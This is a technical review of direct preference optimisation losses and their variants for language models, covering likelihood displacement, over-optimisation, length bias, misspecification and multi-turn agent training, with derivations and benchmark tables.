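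In the most worrying result, DPO made models less likely to refuse unsafe prompts, although the training was meant only to encourage refusal. The researchers had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two replies to each unsafe prompt, marked refusals as better, and ran DPO. The model was already fairly cautious, so for more than 70% of prompts both replies were refusals and a reward model chose between them. Training cut the refusal rate on the unsafe prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

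A direct remedy is to make the loss depend on the chosen output's own probability. Several groups have done this by adding an SFT term:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)\big]$$

With $\lambda$ at 1, the extra term adds 1.61 to the loss of policy A and only 0.32 to that of policy B. DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024 in the paper on their Smaug models, penalises only a fall below the reference policy:

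$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\beta\lambda\max\Big(0,\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}\Big)\Big)\Big]$$

With $\lambda$ at 5, policy A's loss rises to 1.44, while policy B's stays at 0.095. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) instead weakens the downward push on the rejected output's probability, by an amount that depends on the pair's current probabilities.

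These terms help only if displacement is harmful. In the refusal experiment, an SFT term stopped the fall, but discarding the 95% of pairs with the highest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates further. When the researchers trained on a set of human-labelled responses, displacement did not occur. They suspect that it is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has worked well without a remedy. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, measured 53.6% for DPO-Positive and 49.8% for plain DPO on grade-school mathematics, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of variants tested.

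Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, suggest why a model can improve even as its chosen outputs become less likely. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO changed the log-probability of most tokens by less than 2.5, but the token that fell most in a response typically dropped by about 10, making it about 22,000 times less likely. A few such tokens account for much of the drop in the whole response's probability.

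Their variant keeps the combined probability of the two labelled outputs near its starting value. It adjusts DPO for length and adds the penalty

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)^2$$

where the bar marks a probability adjusted for length, the geometric mean over the output's tokens. In the three-output example, if every output is one token long, policy B keeps the total at 0.8 and pays nothing, while policy A lets it fall to 0.22 and pays $1.67\lambda$. Unlike an SFT term, this penalty does not reward the policy for raising the chosen output's probability without limit. The remaining outputs keep their combined share, although probability can still move among them.

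### Near-certain preferences and IPO

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference rate of 99% corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, and a rate of 100% corresponds to an infinite gap. Preference datasets often contain only one judgement per pair, so the recorded rate is 100% even when a second labeller might well have disagreed. For any positive $\beta$, a policy flexible enough to fit each pair separately can then always lower the DPO loss by making the rejected output still less likely.

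In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues trace the problem to the scale on which RLHF and DPO measure preference. Their general objective maximises the average of a function $\Psi$ of the probability that an output beats an alternative, minus a KL penalty. RLHF and DPO are the case where $\Psi$ is the log-odds. On that scale, raising the probability from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 91%.

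Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses the probability itself. An output's reward is then its average win rate, which cannot exceed 1. The same rearrangement that produced the DPO loss gives a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2\Big]$$

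The coefficient $\tau$ plays the part of $\beta$. Training widens the gap between the two outputs until it reaches $1/(2\tau)$ and narrows it again if it overshoots. For a prompt with just two outputs and a fully flexible policy, the change in log-odds that minimises each loss is easy to work out:

| Share of labels favouring the output | DPO, $\beta=0.1$ | IPO, $\tau=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
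| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | Unlimited | 5.0 |

The original evidence that this matters in training was modest. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a synthetic bandit experiment in which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. Language models share parameters across thousands of pairs, and their training usually stops early, so they rarely get near the limit in the bottom row.

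IPO does not prevent displacement. Its loss also depends only on the gap between the labelled outputs, so policies A and B still have the same loss, and Razin and colleagues saw similar falls in probability with IPO. In safety training, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, found that IPO left models helpful and seldom made them refuse harmless requests, but gave only marginal protection against harmful ones. DPO gave much more protection but led to more needless refusals and poorer answers. These differences may have arisen because IPO's fixed target kept the models closer to where they started.

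Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, prove that IPO and DPO share a limitation. Suppose the reference policy already matches human preferences on some prompts and does badly on others. Under mild conditions, any minimiser of either loss that does better on the weak prompts must move away from the ideal on the strong ones. In both losses the gap starts at zero, and moving the policy can nearly always lower the loss further. The objective behind RLHF has much the same property, because its solution reweights the reference policy by reward on every prompt, including those where no change was needed.

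### Length bias, SimPO and ORPO

The log-probability of an output is a sum over its tokens, so longer outputs tend to have lower totals. Suppose a chosen answer has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, and a rejected answer has 100 tokens with an average of −0.6. The chosen answer is more likely per token but far less likely as a whole, because its total is −100 and the rejected answer's is −60. If the loss compares totals, training has to raise the chosen answer's total by more than 40 before it exceeds the rejected answer's.

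DPO compares each answer's total log-probability with its total under the reference policy, which corrects for the lower totals that longer answers usually have. Length still matters because the implicit reward adds up the changes on all the tokens. Raising every token's log-probability by 0.01 adds 5 to the total for a 500-token answer and 1 for a 100-token answer. If labellers also tend to prefer longer answers, the policy can fit many pairs by learning to write longer answers.

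Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the total with the average and dropped the reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an output and $\gamma$ is a target margin. In the example above, with $\beta$ at 2, the chosen answer leads by 0.2. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, this lead is smaller than the target, so the pair still produces a substantial gradient.

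Meng and colleagues also made the change because a positive margin in DPO does not ensure that the model gives the chosen answer a higher average log-probability than the rejected one. After DPO training, it did so for only about half of the training pairs. SimPO trains the average log-probability directly. When the researchers removed the division by length, the model drifted towards longer and worse answers.

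Dropping the reference policy saves memory but also removes the explicit link to the starting model. Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate and varied data to prevent excessive drift. They measured a low KL divergence from the starting model in their own runs, but the loss does not guarantee this on other data.

The main test of SimPO was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 questions with its own. SimPO beat DPO by up to 6.4 percentage points on the length-corrected score. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the two methods produced answers of almost equal average length, so longer answers do not explain SimPO's lead there. On MT-Bench, a smaller test that grades answers from 1 to 10, the two methods scored nearly the same.

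Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) also works without a reference policy. It combines SFT and preference training in a single stage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_c-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}-\log\frac{p_r}{1-p_r}\Big)\Big]$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the length-adjusted probabilities of the two outputs. The first part imitates the chosen output, and the second widens the gap in odds. A developer can therefore start from a model that has had no separate fine-tuning.

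### Over-optimisation as the policy leaves the reference

Policies trained against a reward model eventually exploit its errors, as Anthropic's early experiment with two reward models showed. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its implicit reward is also estimated from limited data. In a 2024 scaling study of DPO, IPO and a related loss, Rafailov and other researchers found that quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. The decline often began during the first pass through the dataset.

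Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, note that the loss on held-out pairs is not a reliable guide to when to stop training, because it only loosely tracks the quality of what the model writes. They attribute over-optimisation to ignoring uncertainty in the reward estimates. If two answers have almost the same estimated reward but one estimate is much less certain, the answer with the more certain estimate is the safer choice. DPO and ordinary RLHF favour whichever estimate is higher, regardless of its certainty.

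Earlier cautious variants came with proven guarantees. One replaces the KL penalty with a stricter measure of divergence, and another adds the SFT term also used as a remedy for displacement. Their guarantees require the data to cover only the policy that the trained model has to match, not every possible policy, but they also assume that the developer knows roughly which distribution the stored outputs came from. That assumption fails for datasets such as UltraFeedback, which contains answers from GPT-4 and other proprietary models whose probabilities are not public.

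Barla and colleagues removed the condition with an ensemble. Their algorithm, PEPO, splits the dataset into $L$ parts and trains a lightweight DPO-style policy $\tilde\pi^{\ell}$ on each. It then generates from

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\propto\min_{\ell}\;\tilde\pi^{\ell}(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta^{\ell}(x)}$$

where $\zeta^{\ell}$ is a correction that puts the policies' implicit rewards on a common scale. Ignore the correction and suppose that two policies give three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The minimum for each answer is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, which becomes 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 after rescaling. The answer that neither policy ranked first wins, because both found it reasonable.

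The proof covers only the tabular case, in which there are finitely many prompts and responses and the policy can set each probability freely. In experiments, PEPO also improved on DPO for three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion. PEPO takes more compute when the model is in use, because several policies have to score each answer. Exact sampling slows down when the policies disagree, and a faster token-by-token version is only approximate.

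Developers usually control drift by adjusting $\beta$, but this works poorly. Cherednichenko and Klypa varied $\beta$ on Llama-3.1 and found no predictable relation between its value and the distance from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.01$, the quality of DPO's answers collapsed.

Such a collapse is easy to measure when a task has a strict output format. Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization*, trained small Qwen2.5 models to turn requests such as "make it warmer" into two numbers that control a loudspeaker's equaliser. They built a map of listeners' preferences from about 90,000 user judgements and used it both to make pairs for offline DPO and to score rollouts for online GRPO. In GRPO, answers in the wrong format received a reward of −1. The table gives the share of correctly formatted answers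 to requests about vocal clarity, a subject that was not in the training data.

| $\beta$ | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 94% | 100% | 98% | 10% |

Stylianou and colleagues attribute DPO's failures to displacement. The loss on a pair of preferred and rejected coordinates can fall while both become less likely. Malformed text can then become more likely, and DPO penalises it only if the dataset contains it. GRPO penalises a new kind of malformed answer as soon as the policy samples one.

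The GRPO columns are strong evidence that online scoring protects the format. The DPO columns are harder to interpret. With $\beta$ at 0, the DPO loss as the researchers write it is the same for every policy, so it has no gradient and training should not change the model. The zeros in the top row may therefore reflect how the untrained model performs with the short training prompt, rather than drift. Untrained models scored 54% and 100%, but with a much more detailed prompt. Drift alone does not explain the larger model's drop from 69% to 10% either. Stylianou and colleagues suggest that a very large $\beta$ can hinder a model in learning the format.

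Starting DPO from a GRPO-trained model gave the best single result. With 16 rollouts per prompt in the GRPO stage, the 1.5B model's score on the preference map, where 1 is the listeners' favourite setting, rose from 0.52 to 0.60, and every answer was valid. But the extra DPO stage raised the larger model's score in two of the five rollout settings and lowered it in the other three.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

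All the failures described so far could in principle come from having too few comparisons. Misspecification, however, persists even with unlimited, perfectly labelled data, because it arises when no setting of the policy's parameters corresponds to the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues construct a small case in which DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training.

Suppose three responses, best, middle and worst, have true rewards of 3, 2 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and assigns them probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, respectively. The policy starts at $\theta=0$, where all three are equally likely. Raising the probability of the middle response always lowers that of the best one. Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons are between middle and worst. Their true rewards differ by 1 and their implicit rewards differ by $\beta\theta$,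 so with $\beta=2$ DPO settles near $\theta=0.5$.

| Response | True reward | Before training | After DPO | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| Worst | 1 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Average reward | | 2.00 | 1.88 | 2.09 |

The policy now correctly ranks the middle response above the worst, but training has also nearly halved the probability of the best response. Online reinforcement learning with the true reward would move $\theta$ the other way, because it maximises the average reward.

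The repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to each response's implicit reward:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_c)+\delta(x,y_c)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_r)-\delta(x,y_r)\Big)\Big]$$

Without restrictions, these numbers could fit the labels by themselves and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO limits them to directions that don't change the policy RLHF would reach from the same starting point. In the example, best and middle must receive the same adjustment, while worst can receive any. The adjustments can then account for the gap between middle and worst, so $\theta$ can fit the gap between best and middle, which it does at −0.25.

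Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did on real language models. Their analysis assumes that $\beta$ is large enough to keep the policy close to the reference, so it is less informative about runs with the usual value of 0.1. It is still unknown how often ordinary preference data produce outright reversals like the one above.

### How much the choice of variant matters

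Papers that introduce a variant usually report that it beats DPO. The results below come from Meng and colleagues, who tested chat ability on two versions of Mistral-7B, and from Li, who trained Qwen 2.5 models on grade-school mathematics. The chat columns give length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and the mathematics columns give the percentage of problems solved.

| Loss | Chat, base model | Chat, instruct model | Mathematics, 1.5B | Mathematics, 7B |
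|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 | 49.8 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 | 52.4 | 81.4 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 | 53.9 | – |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 | 38.2 | 85.8 |

No loss is best in all four columns. SimPO is best in three but last by a wide margin in the other, and IPO and ORPO beat DPO only on the smaller mathematics model.

Li's experiment at 1.5 billion parameters is the most controlled of these comparisons. Li trained models with twenty variants, counting DPO itself, using the same code, data and learning rate, and repeated each run five times. After correcting for the number of tests, Li found no variant significantly better than DPO and only SimPO significantly worse. Li concludes that the choice of loss function makes a difference of about one percentage point and that developers can safely use the original.

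That conclusion is too strong for the data. ORPO scored 4.1 points above DPO and still failed the test, so five runs per variant were too few to rule out gains that a developer would care about. The result for SimPO also depends on its settings. Li describes them as published defaults but lists a $\beta$ of 0.1, whereas Meng and colleagues recommend 2.0 to 2.5. With a $\gamma$ of 0.5, Li's $\beta$ sets a target of making each token of the chosen output about 150 times as likely, on average, as each token of the rejected one. At a $\beta$ of 2, the target is about 1.3 times.

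Li attributes part of SimPO's lead at 7B to formatting rather than reasoning, since its answers followed the expected layout more reliably than those of the other methods. Five training methods that had differed by 19 points on grade-school mathematics scored within 0.54 points of one another on harder competition problems at 1.5 billion parameters.

Uneven tuning can also favour a new variant in comparisons with DPO. Cherednichenko and Klypa ran DPO and IPO with their published default settings but tuned their own method, Suan, by experiment. Meng and colleagues found that tuning was crucial for every offline method they tried, including DPO. They also got significantly better results without changing the loss, by using a stronger reward model to pick the chosen and rejected answers.

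## Extending the loss to tasks with many turns

The partition function cancels from the DPO loss only because both outputs in a pair answer the same prompt. Two attempts at a task with many turns share only their first state. One may open a web page while the other runs a program, and each later state has its own value of the partition function. Whether these values also cancel depends on what determines the next state.

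A developer can avoid the difficulty by comparing single actions taken in the same state, where the original loss applies unchanged, but a rater then has to judge an action without seeing what it leads to. Lang, Calandriello and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, give the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer a question well. Asking the user for details may be the better action, but a rater can hardly tell before reading the user's reply and the chatbot's next answer. Lang and colleagues therefore use preferences between whole conversations.

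### When the action fixes the next state

An ordinary answer already has many steps if each token counts as an action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues derive the DPO loss for this case, using two quantities from reinforcement learning. The value $V(s)$ is the most that any policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, counting future reward minus the KL penalty. $Q(s,a)$ is the same quantity after the policy has committed to action $a$. The best policy has the same form as before, but now separately in every state:

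$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Here $\exp(V(s)/\beta)$ is the normalising constant of state $s$. Adding a token to a text leads to exactly one new text, so $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the value of that next state. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

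When these terms are summed over a whole answer, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the last token is zero, so only the value of the starting state remains:

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V(s_0)$$

Both answers start from the same prompt, so $V(s_0)$ cancels just as $\beta\log Z(x)$ did. The token log-ratios sum to the log-ratio of the whole answer, which gives the ordinary DPO loss.

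The derivation also gives each token an implicit reward. Suppose an answer has three tokens, the states before them have values of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3, and the answer earns a reward of 1 at the end. The tokens' implicit rewards are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.7, which add up to 0.4, the final reward minus the starting value. The second token gets a negative reward even though the answer succeeded, because it made success less likely. In principle, a label on a whole answer can therefore teach a model which of its tokens helped.

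Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any per-token reward in this way, up to changes that affect neither the preferences nor the best policy. The proof requires the compared answers to begin in the same state and run to the end. They give only a handful of examples as evidence that a trained model assigns credit to the right tokens. They trained Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries, then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the position from entry level to management. The implicit reward changed at the tokens of both errors and stayed roughly the same elsewhere.

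They also tested the idea with beam search, which keeps several likely continuations open instead of committing to one token at a time. If the model's probabilities encode future reward, searching for likely text also finds high-reward text. Using five beams raised the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10 to 15% on 256 test prompts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and worse, which they interpret as over-optimisation of the implicit reward.

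### Messages that the model did not write

The token-level argument holds only if the model chooses every token. As Lang and colleagues point out, a conversation also contains tokens from the user, which the model does not control, and tools add more. In *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024) worked out how these outside messages affect the derivation.

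Let $u(\tau)$ be the utility of a complete trajectory, for example 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. After any action but the last, the environment replies before the model acts again, so the action's value is an average over possible replies:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]$$

The same summation then leaves an extra term:

$$u(\tau)=\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}}_{\text{log-ratios}}+\underbrace{V(s_0)}_{\text{starting value}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{T-2}\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big)}_{\text{luck}}$$

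The starting value cancels between two attempts at the same task, but the luck term generally does not, because it differs between attempts. The luck term measures how much better or worse the environment's replies turned out than the agent could have expected when it acted. Xiong and colleagues show that its size is at most four times the square root of the summed variances, with a probability of at least 90%. If every turn is similarly random, this bound is about three times as large for a ten-turn task as for a single turn.

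If the history fully determines each reply, the luck term is zero. Xiong and colleagues argue that this usually holds for a model that solves mathematics problems by running Python code, because the same code gives the same output. The multi-turn DPO loss, M-DPO, is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{M-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^c\mid s_t^c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^c\mid s_t^c)}-\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t^r\mid s_t^r)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^r\mid s_t^r)}\Big)\Big]$$

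where $c$ marks the chosen trajectory and $r$ the rejected one. The sums run only over text that the model wrote. The interpreter's messages stay in the context, where they influence the model's next action, but the training code masks them, so their own probabilities contribute nothing to the loss.

Earlier work had often applied ordinary DPO to the whole transcript, which also trains the model on the tool's output. If an error message in a rejected trajectory has 300 tokens and training makes each one 1% less likely, the log-ratio falls by about 3, as much as if a single token of the model's code had become 20 times less likely. The loss decreases in both cases, but becoming worse at predicting error messages doesn't help the model write better code.

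Writing the probability of each trajectory into the DPO loss is a quicker way to derive M-DPO. The environment's factor $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$ appears in both the policy's probability and the reference policy's, so it cancels from their ratio and leaves the same formula. This derivation doesn't show that M-DPO is exact only when the environment's transitions are deterministic. The factor cancels even when transitions are random, but random transitions still affect which trajectory gets the better label.

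For random environments, such as a conversation with a person, Xiong and colleagues suggest training a value network to estimate the luck term and adding the estimate to the loss as a margin. This would bring back one of the networks that DPO was designed to remove. They left the idea for future work and noted that it makes the distinction between direct preference methods and reinforcement learning less clear.

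They also derived M-KTO, which needs no pairs. It builds on KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimisation), a loss for single outputs marked desirable or undesirable. M-KTO pushes the summed log-ratios of a successful trajectory above a baseline and those of a failed one below it. It relies on the same assumption about the environment.

### Mathematics with a code interpreter

Xiong and colleagues tested both losses on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model to solve problems with a mixture of reasoning and Python. The model then attempted each training problem 30 times, with up to six turns per attempt. A program checked the final answers to label the trajectories as correct or incorrect for training. They repeated the procedure for three rounds, each with new problems and attempts. The table shows the percentage of test problems that Gemma-1.1-7B solved on GSM8K,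 a set of grade-school problems, and on MATH, a harder set.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 77.5 | 46.1 |
| SFT on the model's own correct attempts | 79.2 | 47.3 |
| Ordinary DPO, tool messages unmasked | 81.7 | 48.9 |
| M-DPO, round 1 | 81.5 | 49.1 |
| M-DPO, round 2 | 82.5 | 49.7 |
| M-DPO, round 3 | 83.9 | 51.2 |
| M-DPO, original reference policy throughout | 79.9 | 48.0 |
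| M-KTO | 82.1 | 49.5 |

These scores date from 2024 and are a poor guide to current models, but the comparison between losses is still informative. Masking the tool's messages raised scores by 2.2 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on MATH, and by 1.1 to 2.5 points on the other three models. M-KTO came within a point of M-DPO on those three models.

The model generated new trajectories before every round, so the best result did not come from offline training. The first round was the closest to offline training because all its trajectories existed before preference training began, and it produced about 60% of the total gain on both tests. The remaining gain cannot be attributed entirely to new trajectories, because each round also used a different third of the problems.

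The main runs replaced the reference policy after each round with the model just trained, which let the model drift further from its starting point than the derivation's fixed penalty would. Keeping the original reference policy instead lowered scores by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.2 on MATH. Xiong and colleagues suspect that drift does less harm here because checking the final answer is more accurate than scoring chat with a reward model.

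M-DPO also shares DPO's tendency towards likelihood displacement. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the model's reasoning collapsed within a few steps, and the researchers had to more than halve the rate. Adding an SFT term, a common remedy, kept the chosen trajectories more likely but lowered the final scores to 81.7 and 49.5. The same term helped when the starting model had received only 100 steps of fine-tuning, raising its GSM8K score after one round from 57.8 to 61.0.

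### A gamble that wins most comparisons

When the environment is random, preference pairs can favour the worse action, even in a task with a single decision. Suppose an agent can take a safe action that always earns a reward of 0.7, or a gamble that earns 1 with a probability of 60% and otherwise nothing. The safe action is better because the gamble's average reward is 0.6. But if a developer collects pairs with one attempt of each kind and marks the attempt with the higher reward as chosen, the gamble will be chosen in 60% of the pairs.

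DPO fits this rate by giving the gamble an implicit reward 0.41 higher than the safe action's. The table shows the result when $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference policy gives both actions equal probability.

| Policy | Gamble | Safe action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 50% | 0.65 |
| DPO | 98% | 2% | 0.60 |
| Best policy under the original objective | 27% | 73% | 0.67 |

More data would not help, because the gamble really does win 60% of the time. In Xiong and colleagues' equation, the luck term is 0.4 when the gamble wins and −0.6 when it loses. M-DPO does not subtract this term from the difference in payoff. Doing so would give −0.1 in both cases, which is the true difference between the two actions.

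The labels add to the problem by discarding the size of each win. The gamble wins by 0.3 and loses by 0.7, but every pair counts the same. If labellers instead chose with the noise that the Bradley-Terry model assumes, narrow wins would be less reliable than wide ones. The gamble would then win only 48% of pairs, and DPO would rank the actions correctly. The noise no longer prevents the error when payoffs are large compared with it. If all payoffs were multiplied by ten, the gamble would win 57% of pairs even with Bradley-Terry labels.

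Researchers had found the same weakness in older methods that imitate stored actions that preceded a high return. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a small gambling environment where these methods fail even with infinite data, because some high returns came from chance rather than the agent's choices. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between the criterion for success and the objective used for evaluation. In the example above, the labels measure how often one action beats the other, while the developer cares about the average payoff.

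This suggests that tasks with a pass or fail outcome are less exposed to this problem. Suppose the safe action succeeds 70% of the time and the gamble 60%. If the developer discards pairs in which both attempts succeed or both fail, the safe action wins 61% of the remaining pairs. Chance still makes the labels noisy, but it no longer reverses the ranking of these two actions.

Developers continue to use the plain trajectory-level loss. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies it to research agents, using about 21,000 pairs of stored trajectories, to avoid the cost of online reinforcement learning. The luck term may not be zero for such agents, because a search engine may return different results for the same query on different days. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) starts from trajectory-level DPO but criticises it for a different reason, which is that one comparison between two long trajectories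 provides only coarse supervision for the many steps inside them.

### Constraining visited states: DMPO

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, changed the penalty so that a single normalising constant covers every state. Their loss, DMPO, starts from the occupancy measure $d^\pi(s,a)$, which is the share of the time that an agent following policy $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 gives later turns less weight in this share. Instead of penalising the policy's choices in each state, the new objective penalises the distance between its occupancy measure and that of the reference policy. The formula for the optimum looks familiar:

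$$d^{*}(s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,\exp\Big(\frac{r(s,a)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Since $d$ is one distribution over all states and actions, $Z$ is the same number everywhere. It still doesn't cancel if one trajectory is longer than the other, because the longer one contains more copies of it. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each trajectory's discounted reward by its discounted length. Putting the occupancy measures back in terms of policies, with the environment's probabilities cancelling as before, gives a loss like M-DPO's in which the log-ratio at turn $t$ of a $T$-turn trajectory has the weight

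$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

For a trajectory of five turns, the weights are:

| $\gamma$ | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Close to 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Earlier turns always count for more than later ones, even with almost no discounting. As the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches zero, only the first turn counts and the loss becomes single-turn DPO.

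The weak point is the formula for $d^*$, which assumes the agent can choose the occupancy measure freely. A state contains the whole history, so an agent cannot reach a final state more often without also passing more often through the states that lead to it, yet the formula requires this when the reward comes only at the end. In a random environment, the formula would also make lucky replies more frequent than chance allows. Shi and colleagues acknowledge the constraint, writing that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in dynamic multi-turn environments in general, and describe DMPO as a good approximation. DMPO does not correct for luck either. With a single decision its weight is 1, so it favours the gamble exactly as DPO does.

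They compared the two losses on WebShop, a simulated online shop; ScienceWorld, a text game with elementary science experiments; and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They used expert trajectories as the chosen examples and the fine-tuned model's own attempts, many of them repetitive or meaningless, as the rejected ones. The table shows average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1. Unseen tests contain tasks unlike those in training.

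| Test | Llama-2-7B, DPO | Llama-2-7B, DMPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.641 | 0.666 | 0.637 | 0.643 |
| ScienceWorld, seen | 0.601 | 0.619 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| ScienceWorld, unseen | 0.576 | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.651 |
| ALFWorld, seen | 0.474 | 0.433 | 0.745 | 0.742 |
| ALFWorld, unseen | 0.540 | 0.550 | 0.883 | 0.888 |

DMPO was ahead in eight of ten comparisons, but never by more than 0.025, and its largest deficit was 0.041. A separate test gives clearer support for dividing by length. With Mistral-7B on ScienceWorld, DPO's results fell quickly as the rejected trajectories became longer, while DMPO's held up. The best $\gamma$ was low for noisy rejected trajectories, whose later turns are mostly useless, and higher once the researchers filtered those trajectories out.

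Shi and colleagues also argue that the occupancy penalty teaches an agent to return to familiar states after a mistake. The final loss contains log-ratios only for states in the stored trajectories, so any such effect in other states would have to come from generalisation. DMPO runs the agent in the environment once to produce the rejected trajectories, then trains offline using only the stored data.

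### Labels that judge decisions: contrastive preference learning

The gamble misleads DPO because the labels reflect the quality of the outcome rather than the quality of the decision. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, assume that people judge the decisions themselves. For example, if a robot earns a reward only for reaching its goal, two clips in which it doesn't reach the goal both have a total reward of zero, but a person would prefer the one in which it moves towards the goal. Hejna and colleagues model this preference with regret, the amount by which an action falls short of the best available behaviour.

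Regret is the negative of the advantage $Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and for the optimal policy that difference is exactly $\beta$ times a log-probability. Here the objective rewards randomness in the policy rather than closeness to a reference policy, so no ratio appears. The probability that a labeller prefers segment $+$ to segment $-$ becomes

$$P(+\succ-)=\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi^*(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)-\beta\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi^*(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)\Big)$$

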